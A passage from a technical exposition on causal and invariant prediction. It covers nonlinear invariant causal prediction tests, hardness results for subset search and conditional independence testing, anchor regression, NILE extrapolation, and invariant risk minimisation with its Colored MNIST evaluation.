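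with normal noise terms of equal variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + N_Y + N_2$, and therefore

$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(N_Y - N_2).$$

The last term is independent of both inputs, so a linear regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ is invariant, but one on $X_1$ alone is not, because it cannot fit the curve. With enough data, linear ICP accepts only $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and reports $X_2$ as a cause. A suitable nonlinear test would accept $\{X_1\}$ too, which would remove $X_2$ from the intersection.

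Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared several nonlinear tests and recommended the *invariant residual distribution test* when the environments are separate categories. It fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. The test assumes that the label equals a function of its parents plus noise, and that the size of the noise does not depend on the parents. For example, if the noise grows with rainfall, a wet region will have larger residuals than a dry one even though the same equation holds in both.

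The test can also miss a difference between environments. Suppose $Y = 2X + N$ in one environment and $Y = -X + N$ in another, where $X$ has the same distribution in both and is symmetric around zero. The pooled regression has slope $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which leaves residuals of $1.5X + N$ and $-1.5X + N$. These have identical distributions, so the test accepts the relation even though its sign differs between the environments. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with $X$ within each environment would detect this.

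Heinze-Deml and colleagues ran simulations on a six-variable graph, using each variable in turn as the label. All the nonlinear tests kept the rate of false selections near or below 5%, but they often failed to find the parents. Each output was scored by the number of variables it shared with the true parent set, divided by the number in either set. The best tests scored about a third for a label with one parent and about a tenth for the label with three. The more parents there are, the more likely some subset of them passes the test and removes the rest from the intersection. If no environment disturbs one of the parents, for instance, its contribution may be indistinguishable from noise, so a subset without it can pass.

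From this, Heinze-Deml and colleagues conclude that high power becomes hard to achieve with more than two parents. The conclusion is based on one graph, in which only one variable had three parents and a variable with two parents had effects that cancelled each other. A larger sample did not always increase power. For the label with one parent, power fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000, because the larger sample made a slight bias in the regressions detectable, which led the test to reject the true set.

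They also applied the method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine candidate causes. The test accepted three sets: one contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with various economic variables. No variable was in all three, so their intersection, the method's output, was empty. But every accepted set included one of the two mortality rates, so if the assumptions hold, at least one of them is a cause, with the stated confidence. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group a *defining set*, and it recovers some of the information that the intersection discards when two variables are close substitutes. The assumptions are debatable here because they exclude any direct influence of the continent on fertility.

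Someone who wants predictions rather than a list of causes can use the accepted sets directly. Heinze-Deml and colleagues predicted the change in fertility between 1973 and 2008 for countries on a continent left out of the fitting. ICP intervals meant to contain the true change 80% of the time did so for 88% of countries, compared with 61% for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used all nine variables. The ICP intervals cover the predictions of every accepted model, so they are typically much wider. One can instead predict from the accepted set with the lowest prediction error, but *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) warns that a single mistake by the invariance test can then make predictions much worse, and also tries averaging over several accepted sets.

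### Why no test works for every nonlinear relation

A test that compares temperature at a given altitude in Austria and Switzerland without assuming a formula has to use stations at similar altitudes, because altitude is continuous and no two stations share exactly the same value. It also has to assume that the distribution of temperature changes slowly with altitude.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a test of whether two variables are independent given a continuous third one has a false-rejection rate of at most $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally independent. Then, at any sample size, it also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ for every distribution in which they are conditionally dependent, so it does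 no better than rejecting at random with probability $\alpha$. The theorem also applies to testing whether two conditional distributions are equal, which is the test ICP needs. It does not apply if the conditioning variable takes only a few values, because one can then compare the environments separately at each value.

So a nonlinear version of ICP that can identify any causal parents can keep its guarantee only for a restricted class of distributions, and the user has to judge whether the data come from that class. Shah and Peters propose a test that relies instead on the accuracy of two regressions, which statisticians know better how to assess. With two environments, the user would regress both the label and a 0–1 indicator of the environment on $X_S$, then check whether the residuals are correlated. Under mild conditions, the test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean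 squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. It would miss an environment that changed only the spread of the label, since the residuals would then be uncorrelated.

### The number of subsets

A set of $p$ candidate variables has $2^p$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty. In the experiments in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), an exhaustive search took roughly twice as long with each added variable. A greedy search was much faster but found the exact set of parents less often. Neither search was reliable with nine variables and 600 observations per environment.

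Some shortcuts keep the guarantee. If the empty set passes, the output must be empty and the search can stop. If one can assume at most $s$ parents, the number of subsets to test grows only like $p^s$. A preliminary regression can also shortlist the candidates, but it adds another possible source of error because any parent it drops is lost. Peters and colleagues combined the last two shortcuts on data from 6,170 yeast genes. They shortlisted ten candidates per gene and tested sets of at most three, leaving 176 subsets per gene.

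Gu and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential search. They consider two environments and assume that the exact covariances of all the variables are known, so there is no sampling error. The task is to decide whether any non-empty subset of predictors has the same non-zero regression weights in both environments. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also make a large class of famously difficult problems solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

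The proof encodes logic puzzles as regressions. Each puzzle is a list of $k$ clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and solving it means finding values that make all the clauses true. A clause with three terms can be true in seven ways. Gu and colleagues create one variable for each way, plus one more, which gives $7k + 1$ variables. They choose the covariances in the second environment so that a subset is invariant only if it includes one way of making each clause true and these ways don't contradict each other. Each solution of the puzzle then corresponds to exactly one invariant subset, so finding such a subset solves the puzzle.

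If the usual belief is right, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every problem of this kind. More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact. The problem remains hard even when the environments identify the right set, and in the worst case, finding a sufficiently close approximation is hard too. But the theorem does not show that typical datasets are hard, and an exhaustive search over a dozen variables is still feasible. The theorem is also about selecting columns, so it does not directly cover methods that learn a representation.

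Extra assumptions can remove the barrier. If the parents are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, a regression on any one parent alone gives it the same weight in every environment, so the variables can be examined one at a time. Gu and colleagues use this idea in an estimator that minimises the pooled squared error plus a penalty on each variable's weight, with a larger penalty for variables whose individual regressions differ more between environments. Between environments A and B above, the weight for $X_1$ stays at 1 and the weight for $X_2$ moves from 0.67 to 0.83, so only $X_2$ is penalised. Strengthening the penalty moves the solution gradually from ordinary least squares to the causal rule. A more general version examines larger groups of variables, which takes longer to compute but needs weaker assumptions.

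*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) treats the choice of variables as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no decisions, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. In *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) create artificial environments instead of using recorded ones. They resample a single dataset so that the variables at the top of the causal graph change their distribution, then look for parent sets that keep the conditional distribution of each variable stable. The running time grows only with the square of the number of variables, and they report speed-ups of up to 25 times over earlier methods. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because they assume a sparse graph with no hidden common causes and first narrow down each variable's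 possible parents.

### Why this does not work on pixels

All these methods select from the input variables, which in a photograph are pixels. A pixel that shows a cow's leg in one picture may show grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels contains the animal and leaves out the pasture. If we treat the picture as the cause of the label, then arguably every pixel is a parent, and even a perfect search for parents would exclude nothing. Searching every subset would also be impossible in practice, because even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and therefore about $10^{236}$ subsets.

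Gu and colleagues use cows and camels as an illustration, but their variables are body shape, background colour, and the temperature or time at which the photograph was taken. An earlier step must extract these from the image. If that step mixes shape and background in each of its outputs, like the two instruments described earlier, selecting among those outputs will not separate the two.

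## When is predicting from causes the best choice?

Even when the causal parents are known, the user has to decide whether to predict from them alone and ignore every other variable that carries information about the label.

Arjovsky and colleagues make a strong claim in favour of doing so. They state that three properties of a predictor $v$ always occur together: $v$ is invariant across all the environments that valid interventions can produce, $v$ has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, and $v$ uses only the label's causal parents, predicting the average label for their values:

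$$v(x) = \mathbb{E}_{N_Y}\left[f_Y(\text{Pa}(Y), N_Y)\right].$$

They introduce the claim with the words "one can show", and the paper's appendix contains no proof. An intervention is valid, under their definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. The causal graph still has no loops.
2. The expected label given its parents stays the same.
3. The variance of the label given its parents stays within a finite range.

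The claim depends on $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ containing *all* the distributions that valid interventions can produce. The definition doesn't limit how the other variables can change.

For squared error, the part about risk has a short proof. Let $m(x)$ be the expected label given the parents, and let $\sigma^2_{\max}$ be the upper limit on the variance of the label's noise. The predictor $m$ is wrong only by that noise, so its risk never exceeds $\sigma^2_{\max}$. Now take a predictor $v$ that differs from $m$ at some input $x^*$. A valid intervention can fix every input at $x^*$ and raise the noise to its limit, and the risk of $v$ is then

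$$\sigma^2_{\max} + \left(v(x^*) - m(x^*)\right)^2,$$

which is larger. The proof needs an environment that cuts every link from the label to its effects. If no such environment can occur, another predictor may do better.

The part about invariance also needs a wide range of interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues note that in their three-variable model, a regression that uses no inputs is invariant too. It predicts zero everywhere, which is the average label as long as the environments change only the variances. An intervention that shifts the mean of the cause is enough to rule it out.

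### What changes when shifts are bounded

Take $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ has variance 1, and $X_2 = Y + M$, where $M$ is independent noise with mean zero. The environments differ only in the variance of $M$, which can be anything from 0 to $V$. In the weather example, household fuel use would always follow temperature, but more loosely in some countries than in others.

The causal rule predicts $Y = X_1$ and has a risk of 1 everywhere. Consider instead a rule with weight $a$ on $X_2$ and $1 - a$ on $X_1$. Its error is $(1-a)N - aM$, so its worst-case risk is

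$$(1-a)^2 + a^2 V.$$

This is smallest at $a = 1/(1+V)$, where it equals $V/(1+V)$. That is 0.5 for $V = 1$, 0.9 for $V = 9$, and below 1 for every finite $V$. The mixed rule is not invariant, because the best weights change with the variance of $M$, but it beats the causal rule in every permitted environment, not just the worst one.

The advantage requires only a rough estimate of $V$. If the true variance is $v$, a rule designed for $V$ has risk $(V^2 + v)/(1+V)^2$, which exceeds the causal rule's risk of 1 only when $v$ is greater than $2V + 1$. A rule designed for $V = 9$ therefore remains better than the causal rule until the variance reaches 19. At a variance of 1,000, its risk is about 10.8.

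The kind of change between environments matters as well as its size. If we add one environment in which $X_2$ is small random noise unrelated to the label, no rule can achieve a risk below 1 there, because the inputs contain no information about $N$. The causal rule has a risk of 1 in every environment, so it is worst-case optimal again, even though every variance is bounded.

### Anchor regression

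*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) turns this trade-off into a method for linear models. The method uses an *anchor*, a variable $A$ that no other variable in the system influences and that explains some of the variation in the training data. The anchor can be a label for the environment each example came from. The user needs it for training but not for prediction.

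The method splits the residual $Y - X^\top b$ into the part that a linear regression on $A$ can predict, written $P_A(Y - X^\top b)$, and the rest. For an anchor that records the environment, the first part is the average residual in each environment. Anchor regression then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left((\text{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right],$$

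where $\text{Id}$ leaves its argument unchanged. A large $\gamma$ makes it costly to be systematically wrong in particular environments.

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the anchor's influence before fitting, which is called partialling out. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which equals the causal effect if the anchor influences the label only through $X$ and is unrelated to any hidden common cause.

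Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable $H$ that influences both the input and the label:

$$X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but because of $H$, least squares gives $X$ a weight of about 1.67. Working out the objective for this model gives a weight of $1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$. Suppose that in a test environment a constant shift $t$ takes the place of $A$. The mean squared errors are then:

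| Method | Weight on $X$ | $t = 0$ | $t = 1.8$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal weight has the same error under every shift, but its error is the largest of the four when there is no shift. It beats least squares once the shift exceeds 2, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ once the shift exceeds about 3.5.

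The main theorem shows that, for a linear system, the objective above is exactly the worst-case mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts act in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and can be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strong. Least squares is therefore optimal against shifts as large as those in the training data, and $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts about 2.2 times as large. The theorem holds even if the anchor directly affects the label or the hidden variable, in which case the data may no longer determine the causal effect.

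Hidden variables can also make the causal rule a poor choice against shifts of any size. In the model above, moving $H$ by $t$ adds $4t^2$ to the error of the causal weight but only $t^2$ to that of the partialling-out weight. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal effect predicts worse than all three alternatives, whatever the size of the shift. This does not contradict the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues, because moving $H$ changes the expected label given its observed parent, so the intervention is invalid under their definition.

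Anchor regression protects only against shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training, and it detects only changes in averages. In the original three-variable example, the environments differ in their variances, but every average is zero, so the penalised term is zero for every $b$. Anchor regression therefore gives the same answer as pooled least squares for any finite $\gamma$.

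Martin Emil Jakobsen noticed that, on finite samples, the estimator coincides with the K-class estimators, which econometricians have used since the 1950s. His *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) shows that K-class estimators in general are robust to bounded interventions on variables from outside the system.

### Nonlinear causal functions

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) ask the same question without assuming linearity. In their model, $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the causal function and the noise $\xi$ may depend on a hidden variable $H$ that also influences $X$. The inputs can include an effect of the label, because the label's own noise can serve as the hidden variable. In the bounded example above, $N$ is the hidden variable, since it reaches $X_2$ through the label.

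For any predictor $g$, the risk under an intervention $i$ on the inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[(f(X) - g(X))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\xi^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))\right].$$

The middle term is the risk of the causal function $f$, which is the same under every intervention. The first term can only add to it. A different predictor can therefore have a lower risk than $f$ only through the last term, by using the inputs to guess part of the noise. If an intervention makes the inputs independent of $H$, the last term is zero and no predictor has a lower risk than $f$.

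Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention *confounding-removing*. They show that if the set of possible interventions contains at least one, the causal function is worst-case optimal, whether or not it is linear. They also prove that, for linear models, the causal function is the unique optimum whenever interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

When neither condition holds, another function may be better than $f$, but the mean squared difference between $f$ and any function whose worst-case risk is no higher is at most four times the variance of $\xi$. A non-causal optimum never has a higher worst-case risk than $f$ if the changes that occur lie within the set of interventions the user planned for, but it can if they go beyond that set. The causal function is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who cannot say how large the changes will be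 or what kind they will be.

A user who knows which interventions are possible still needs training data that determine the optimal function. Two causal models can produce the same training distribution but respond differently to an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues construct a family of such models in which an intervention sets the input to a multiple of the hidden variable. The training data do not determine the scale of that variable, so they do not determine how the label will respond. Any linear predictor other than the causal one can then do arbitrarily badly.

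To exclude such cases, they require either that at least one intervention is confounding-removing or that every intervention preserves the way the hidden variable enters the inputs, as a simple shift does. The training data then determine a predictor with nearly the best possible worst-case risk, provided that they determine $f$ on their support (the input values that can occur in training) and that the interventions produce no inputs outside it.

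### Inputs outside the training range

Even without hidden variables, it is hard for training data to cover the support. Arjovsky recalls a medical problem that Donald Rubin studied in 1974. A model predicted outcomes from a patient's characteristics and treatment, but made large errors for patients who received a treatment that similar patients had rarely been given. If the inputs are the label's causal parents, this is covariate shift, which ERM handles given enough data, provided that every combination of patient characteristics and treatment can occur in training. More data of the same kind will not supply combinations that never occur.

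If the function is linear, however, the missing region does not matter. Two points determine a straight line, so exact values over any small interval determine a linear function everywhere. The same is true with several inputs if the training data vary in every direction. If two linear functions agree throughout a small region, their difference is a linear function that is zero there, and therefore zero everywhere.

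A general nonlinear function has no such property. Suppose a model predicts crop yield from rainfall, and every farm in the training data receives between 300 and 600 millimetres. Let $f$ be a curve that fits these farms perfectly. For any number $k$, the curve

$$f(x) + k \cdot \max(0,\, x - 600)^2$$

fits them equally well. At 800 millimetres the two curves differ by $40{,}000k$, which can be as large as one likes in either direction. Both curves are continuous, and they have the same slope at 600 millimetres, so the training data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

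Christiansen and colleagues formalise this as an impossibility theorem. Suppose that $f$ can be any continuous function and that the permitted interventions can move the inputs into some region outside the training support. Then for every predictor and every number $c$, there is a causal model that fits the training distribution exactly but in which the predictor's worst-case risk is at least $c$ above the best possible. The theorem holds even if the training data determine $f$ perfectly on their support. A user who knows the causal parents therefore knows which variables to use, but still cannot determine what to predict from them outside the training support.

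Linear functions can be extrapolated because they are inflexible, and the same is true of some curved functions. Christiansen and colleagues need only assume that any two candidate functions that agree on the training support agree everywhere. Quadratic functions satisfy this, as do weighted sums of any fixed list of functions, provided that any such sum that is zero on the whole support is zero everywhere. But the true function must belong to the chosen family. If yield follows a quadratic up to 600 millimetres of rain and collapses in a flood, the quadratic extrapolates wrongly. Arjovsky points out that the usual theory for a single distribution does not need this assumption, because it bounds the gap between training and test error even when the true relation lies outside the family of models.

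A weaker assumption, that the slope of $f$ never exceeds $K$, gives a weaker guarantee. If no test input is further than $\delta$ from the training support, two such functions that agree at the edge of the support can differ by at most $2\delta K$ at a test input. The excess worst-case risk is then at most $4\delta^2K^2$ if every intervention is confounding-removing. With $K = 1$, this bound is 0.04 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 4 at $\delta = 1$, so it is useful only close to the training data.

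A related theorem limits nonlinear versions of anchor regression. Even if $f$ is linear, the anchor may influence the inputs through an unknown nonlinear function. The training data then cannot show how far the inputs will move when the anchor leaves its training range, so bounding the anchor no longer bounds the shift in the inputs. If a hidden variable also links the inputs to the label, any predictor other than $f$ can do arbitrarily badly. A similar problem arises when the anchor is a category, such as a hospital, and the test data come from a hospital not in the training set.

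### Extrapolation by assumption

Christiansen and colleagues also propose NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), a method that explicitly adds the missing assumption that the causal function continues as a straight line outside the range of the training inputs. Inside the range, NILE fits a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. At each end, it extends the curve in a straight line from the value and slope there, so the fit inside the range determines the whole function.

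The fit also has to deal with hidden common causes. Like anchor regression, NILE uses a variable $A$ that influences the input. It minimises the squared error plus two penalties, one on the part of the residuals that a smooth function of $A$ can predict and one on curvature. It sets the weight on the first penalty to the smallest value at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between $A$ and the residuals. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of a version with fixed tuning settings approaches the best possible as the sample grows, if the true function has the assumed form, at least one intervention is confounding-removing, and $A$ influences the input strongly enough to identify the function.

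Simulations with datasets of 200 observations compared NILE with a flexible instrumental-variables method and with a spline that also continues as a straight line outside the training range but ignores hidden causes. Within the training range, the flexible method was slightly more accurate than NILE. Outside it, NILE had the lower worst-case error, and its advantage over the plain spline grew with the influence of the hidden cause. But every true function in these simulations continued as a straight line, as NILE assumes. The results therefore show how much the assumption helps when it is correct, but give no evidence that real causal functions behave this way.

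NILE, as described and tested, takes one input and one anchor. Christiansen and colleagues say it could in principle handle more, but the computation becomes burdensome even with a few variables, so it is impractical for images. Arjovsky and colleagues also accept that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of the training environments. They therefore assume that the final predictor is linear in a set of learned features. This assumption determines how the predictor extrapolates from a new input's features, but the network that computes those features is still nonlinear.

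## What does invariant risk minimisation optimise?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns the representation $\Phi$ and the final predictor $w$ together. Arjovsky and colleagues call $w$ the classifier even when the label is a number. They state the problem as

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi),$$

where $e$ runs over the training environments and $w$ must satisfy the constraint

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every classifier } w' \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

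The sum is the ERM objective with each environment weighted equally. The constraint requires that, given the features from $\Phi$, no classifier has a lower risk than $w$ in any training environment. A representation that includes the background of a photograph violates this constraint, because the best weight on grass is higher in an environment where 90% of cows stand in pasture than in one where 80% do.

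The constraint alone would allow useless predictors, so IRM also minimises the sum of the risks across environments. In the three-variable model with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, if $\Phi$ and $w$ are linear, only $Y = X_1$ and the rule that always predicts zero meet the constraint. Their total risks over the two environments are 30 and 60 respectively, so IRM selects $Y = X_1$. The ERM rule has a total risk of only 1.9, but it breaks the constraint.

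### Equal conditional expectations

For squared loss, the best prediction for an input with features $h$ is the average label of such inputs, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the same quantity. If the label is 0 or 1, the conditional expectation is the probability $p$ of a 1, and the best output is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is different for every $p$. With either loss, then, a single $w$ can be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ only if

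$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. The converse holds too, as Kamath and colleagues prove, provided that $w$ can be any function of the features.

This requirement is weaker than that of ICP, which compares whole distributions. IRM therefore accepts the true cause in the three-variable model, whereas ICP rejects it because the label's noise varies. The difference disappears for binary labels, whose average determines their whole distribution.

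The requirement applies only to feature values that the environments share. Suppose the cameras in each country stamp a different logo on their pictures, and $\Phi$ keeps the logo. No feature value then occurs in both countries, so the requirement holds automatically, and $w$ can apply a separate rule to each country, including rules that rely on grass.

### From the constraint to a penalty

Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, because checking a single $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier in every environment, and $\Phi$ changes at each training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

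$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathbb{D}$ in the objective. *Invariant Risk Minimization* first derives $\mathbb{D}$ for squared loss and a linear $w$.

An obvious candidate is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. To see why it fails, take the representation $\Phi = (X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the effect gets through, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only the cause. The penalty should fall smoothly to zero as $c$ does. But for any non-zero $c$, least squares compensates for the scaling by giving $cX_2$ a weight of $\frac{s}{c(s+1)}$, which grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. The squared distance is

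$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

With $s = 10$, the penalty is 1.65 at $c = 1$, 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,300 at $c = 0.01$, but drops abruptly to zero at $c = 0$. Gradient descent would therefore increase $c$, moving away from the invariant representation at $c = 0$. Regularising the regression heavily did not solve the problem.

The infinite weights come from inverting a matrix to find the best classifier. A better penalty skips the inversion and measures how badly $w$ violates the normal equations, which a least-squares solution must satisfy:

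$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)^\top \Phi(X^e)\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi(X^e)$ is a row of features. The penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example, the penalty equals $c^2 s^2$, which decreases smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

Training could still shrink this penalty towards zero by rescaling alone, because halving every feature and doubling $w$ cuts it to a quarter without changing the predictions. Fixing $w$ at some non-zero value and learning only $\Phi$ prevents this. In principle, the fix doesn't restrict which predictors can be learned, because a flexible enough representation can do whatever the classifier would have done.

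### The step proved only for linear predictors

If the classifier is fixed anyway, it might as well be $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Then only the first feature affects the prediction, and the classifier reduces to the number 1.0. Arjovsky and colleagues justify this with a theorem about linear predictors. Let $v$ be the weights of the whole model, and let each risk be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ splits into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

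$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

This condition means that slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the risk in any environment. If $w$ is optimal, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero, and multiplying that gradient by $w$ gives the condition. To prove the converse, we build a representation that ignores the direction of each environment's risk gradient with respect to $v$. The condition makes those directions perpendicular to $v$, so the representation can still express $v$.

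In the three-variable model, the pairs of weights that satisfy the condition in each environment form an ellipse. The ellipses for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ meet only at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the two predictors found above. Because these solutions are separate points, the result of training can depend on the initial weights.

The theorem does not apply to nonlinear representations. Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor that is invariant in the full sense still passes the scalar test, and that allowing several features with a linear classifier would not make the test stricter. But a predictor can pass without being invariant, because the test compares it only with rescaled copies of itself. Suppose the average label is 3 in one environment and 5 in another. A representation that always outputs zero passes, since any multiple of zero is zero, even though predicting 3 in the first environment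 and 5 in the second would be better. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to eliminate such predictors but left open whether some would survive. Kamath and colleagues later constructed cases in which some do.

### The final objective

For squared loss, the scalar version of the normal-equation penalty is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to the fixed classifier. That derivative exists for other losses too. Using it in general gives IRMv1, the version that people actually train:

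$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

The notation means multiplying the model's output by a dummy number $w$, differentiating the risk with respect to $w$, and evaluating the derivative at $w = 1$.

For the ERM rule from the three-variable model, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, the derivative is about $+0.59$ in the environment with $s = 10$ and $-0.59$ in the one with $s = 20$. This is because the predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of about 0.69. The causal rule, $Y = X_1$, has no penalty, but its total risk is higher by much more than 0.69, so IRMv1 ranks it above the ERM rule only if $\lambda$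 is above about 41.

In practice, one estimates the derivative from a small random batch of examples, and squaring this noisy estimate makes the penalty too large on average. For the rule $Y = X_1$ with $s = 10$, the true derivative is zero, but an estimate from 100 examples has a variance of 4, so its square averages 4. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply two estimates from separate batches. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the product averages to the true squared derivative.

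### Why not match the features themselves?

Many methods for domain adaptation, which transfers a classifier to a new environment using unlabelled data from it, also learn "invariant" representations, but they look for features that have the same *distribution* in both environments. IRM allows the distribution of the features to change, as long as the average label given the features stays the same.

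Matching distributions removes a true cause whenever that cause is more common, larger or more variable in one environment than in another. In the weather-station example, a method that matches distributions would have to discard altitude, because the distribution of altitude differs between Austria and Switzerland. In the three-variable model, it would have to discard every linear feature, because the variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and every other weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ also changes its variance.

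Changes in the label cause trouble too. Suppose half the labels are positive in the training environment and 90% in the new one. A classifier that is accurate in training predicts "positive" about half the time. If its features have the same distribution in both environments, it also does so in the new one, where at most 60% of its answers can then be right. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20%, which seems to be a slip.)

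A refinement matches the distribution of the features separately for each value of the label. This allows for changes in how common each label is, but not in what the examples of a label look like. For example, if one environment contains more 1s and another more 4s, the distribution of shape features differs between them even among digits with the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues analyse binary classification with random label noise, where only the frequencies of a finite set of inputs change between environments. The raw input is then already an invariant representation, but for almost every pair of environments, no useful representation meets the refinement's matching condition.

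### Colored MNIST

The main test of IRM on a neural network was Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten-digit dataset in which colour is a misleading clue. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed it in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but reverse the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% and 10% in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

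A rule that uses only shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time in any environment, while one that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise is essential to the design because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly. Since colour depends on the final label, it carries information about which labels were flipped.

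Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training environments, with ten runs per method. The greyscale baseline is ERM trained on images without colour, so it cannot use the misleading clue.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
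| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy exceeded 85%, the most that any rule could achieve on fresh data from the two environments combined, so it must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher, 6 points below the greyscale baseline. IRM was not fully invariant, because the probability of each label given its most extreme outputs still differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples with such outputs.

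This result is weaker than it looks because of how the training settings were chosen. According to *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the settings, they came from a random search over 50 trials. The penalty weight was about 91,257, switched on after 190 of the 501 training steps. Kamath and colleagues report that the search chose the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training *and test* environments, which isn't possible when the test environment is new. They also report that the settings for ERM were arbitrary.

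*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows how much IRM's accuracy depends on the data used to choose its settings. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 10.1% in the environment with reversed colours, compared with 10.0% for ERM. With settings chosen on data from the reversed environment itself, IRM scored 65.2%. A network that relies on colour is more accurate in the training environments, so choosing settings by accuracy there favours it.

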